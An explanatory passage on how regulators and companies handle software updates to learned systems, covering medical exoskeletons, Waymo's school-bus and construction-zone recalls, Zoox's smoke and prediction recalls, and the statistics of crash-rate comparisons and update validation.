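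These plans are available for powered leg exoskeletons that help people with paralysed or weakened limbs walk, because the FDA regulates these exoskeletons as medical devices. An exoskeleton sold only to help healthy people hike would generally fall outside this system. For a network that trains on one recording of each new wearer, a plan might limit the number of training steps, list the tests that the new weights must pass before the motors start, and require the original weights to be restored if a test fails.

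| Rule | Fleet-wide update | Learning on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | covered | unclear |
| UN Regulation 157 | covered, through Regulation 156 | unclear |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | covered | covered, with changes described in advance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | covered | covered, within limits from the risk assessment |
| US change plans for medical devices | covered, if in the plan | covered, if in the plan |

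The rules that allow an individual machine to learn require developers to set limits on that learning beforehand. A certified weight region would define such a limit exactly, but none of these rules requires one, and a company can propose to test each update instead.

### School buses and a changed predictor

US companies can install new driving software without asking NHTSA first. When they decide that a version had a safety defect, they file a recall, and they may file it after fixing the defect. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means replacing the software on cars it owns.

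Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in 3,067 robotaxis. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. A long-standing feature, meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, began causing this problem after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved it on.

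Waymo doesn't say whether the changed part was a neural network. Testing the predictor alone might not have revealed the fault, because it arose from the way an older feature used the new predictions. The predictor could have become more accurate on average. A proof about the old predictor combined with that feature would no longer have applied after the release, although the feature, which moved the car, hadn't changed.

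The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". Its filing doesn't describe the validation further. With the correction, staying still for a school bus takes priority over clearing its path. Waymo linked no collisions to the behaviour, but it did link 12 traffic citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

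The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Before Waymo filed the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had fixed the software and whether it had stopped driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, as the district had requested. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its correction made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the district had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo told it about software updates.

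One later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed.

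In that case the car stopped and stayed still until a person gave it wrong information. A proof that the car always waits when the bus has active signals wouldn't cover a wrong answer about those signals. The safety case has to include the remote assistants, the pictures they see and the time they have to answer.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

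Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software correction. This shows that the correction didn't end the problem, but not that the cars became worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the correction is much longer. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two thirds would fall after the correction even though the monthly rate had dropped from five to two. Comparing the periods properly would require the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

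### Closed freeways

Waymo filed a recall in June 2026 because 3,871 of its vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The software sometimes didn't recognise the zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo doesn't attribute the defect to a learned component.

On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

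The two groups of incidents looked similar but differed in ways that matter for testing. The first involved ramp signs and closures that Waymo could have known about in advance. In the second, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Passing a test that repeated only the Phoenix situations might therefore not have shown how the cars would respond in California.

The final remedy makes the car better at recognizing construction zones, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters a zone. The company began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Its filing doesn't describe how Waymo tested the remedy.

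NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall while Waymo was still developing the remedy, and the restriction on freeway driving protected the public in the meantime. In another recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA records that Waymo similarly added weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on the software. Reducing the operational design domain in this way is much faster than making a network safe in the excluded conditions, and it works as long as the company can tell where those conditions occur.

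### Smoke and an overconfident prediction

Smoke is harder to exclude than freeways because a company often can't predict where a fire will start. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke before firefighters had placed cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote operator then guided it back.

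Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July, it released software to all 105 affected vehicles to improve how they detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records and reports no injuries. It doesn't describe how it tested the new software or name a learned component as the cause.

One event gives developers little to test against. The new software might detect the smoke in the 20 June recording but still miss thinner smoke, smoke at night or smoke with flashing lights behind it. Zoox says it will continue to monitor the cars and update their software, which is the kind of post-release work ISO 21448 calls for.

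Zoox's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns a trajectory prediction and gives more detail about the company's checks. Zoox explains that at more than 40 miles per hour, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car edging out of a driveway. The software expected the car to continue into the road and planned a path accordingly. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi might be unable to avoid it. An empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car this way in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, without injuries.

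Zoox paused all driverless driving. Two days later, it resumed in areas with lower maximum speeds, after simulations and analysis showed that the problem arose only above 40 miles per hour. It tested a correction in simulation and on vehicles with drivers, cleared it internally for safety and had installed it on all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

A robustness certificate might not have revealed this fault, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. A conformal prediction region could have contained the stopped car if the calibration data included enough similar cases, but coverage averaged over all traffic doesn't guarantee coverage in those cases. Zoox's filing doesn't identify the predictor as a neural network, although a learned predictor could easily fail this way.

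### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A fleet can have defects like these and still crash much less often than human drivers do. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile for Waymo, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

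According to Carrier Management (2026), the Waymo figure comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and the human figure from about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. Chance alone can't explain the gap. If the crashes were independent, the data would be compatible with a true reduction of roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

The average combines cities with very different results. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but that result is uncertain because Waymo had driven relatively little there.

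The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports other limits to the comparison. Waymo's cars didn't drive on freeways without a driver during the study, and 22 per cent of the human drivers' crashes happened there. The cars often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Researchers also had to read individual crash descriptions to decide which crashes to count, which they consider impractical as fleets grow. They want a national system for reporting crashes and mileage.

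Waymo's published figures cover a longer period. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death, than Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a September update, Waymo also reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, or 841 fewer crashes. All these figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

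The reduction in serious crashes is 55, which implies that Waymo's estimate for human drivers is about 58 and its own total is about three. One or two more crashes would barely change the comparison with human drivers but would greatly change an estimate of whether Waymo's own rate had risen. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, covering driving up to December 2025, used human crash rates for surface streets, so it did not directly compare freeway driving.

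### Why a good record does not certify the next version

The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than average human drivers on the city streets where they operated. But the record covers a series of software versions over a mixture of ordinary trips, and a new version may behave differently.

Serious crashes are too rare to reveal such a difference quickly. Three in 271 million miles is about one per 90 million. A new version that was ten times as dangerous would have one every nine million miles on average. If it drove 10 million miles before the next release replaced it, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that it caused no serious crash. Adding those crash-free miles to the earlier mileage would slightly lower the fleet's recorded crash rate.

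Minor crashes can reveal a problem sooner. At 1.28 per million miles, a fleet would have about 13 crashes in 10 million miles on average, so a version that doubled the rate would probably stand out. But the overall rate may not reveal a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. Suppose construction zones account for one mile in 10,000, and a new version crashes there at 100 times the average rate. The fleet's overall crash rate would rise by only about 1 per cent, from 1.28 to 1.29 per million miles.

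Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in crash data. Waymo linked no collisions to the school bus defect, so its crash rate was the same as if the cars had waited. The insurance institute's study couldn't have revealed the construction zone defect, because it included no driverless freeway miles.

Developers can get more relevant evidence by counting encounters with the situation that an update is meant to handle. To be 95 per cent confident that a new version wrongly passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Simulation and closed tracks can provide many of these encounters without putting children at risk, if the simulated buses, signals and traffic resemble the real ones. Companies can also release an update to a few cars first, as Waymo did when it installed its school bus correction in stages over 12 days. However,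 a few cars may take a long time to encounter 3,000 stopped buses.
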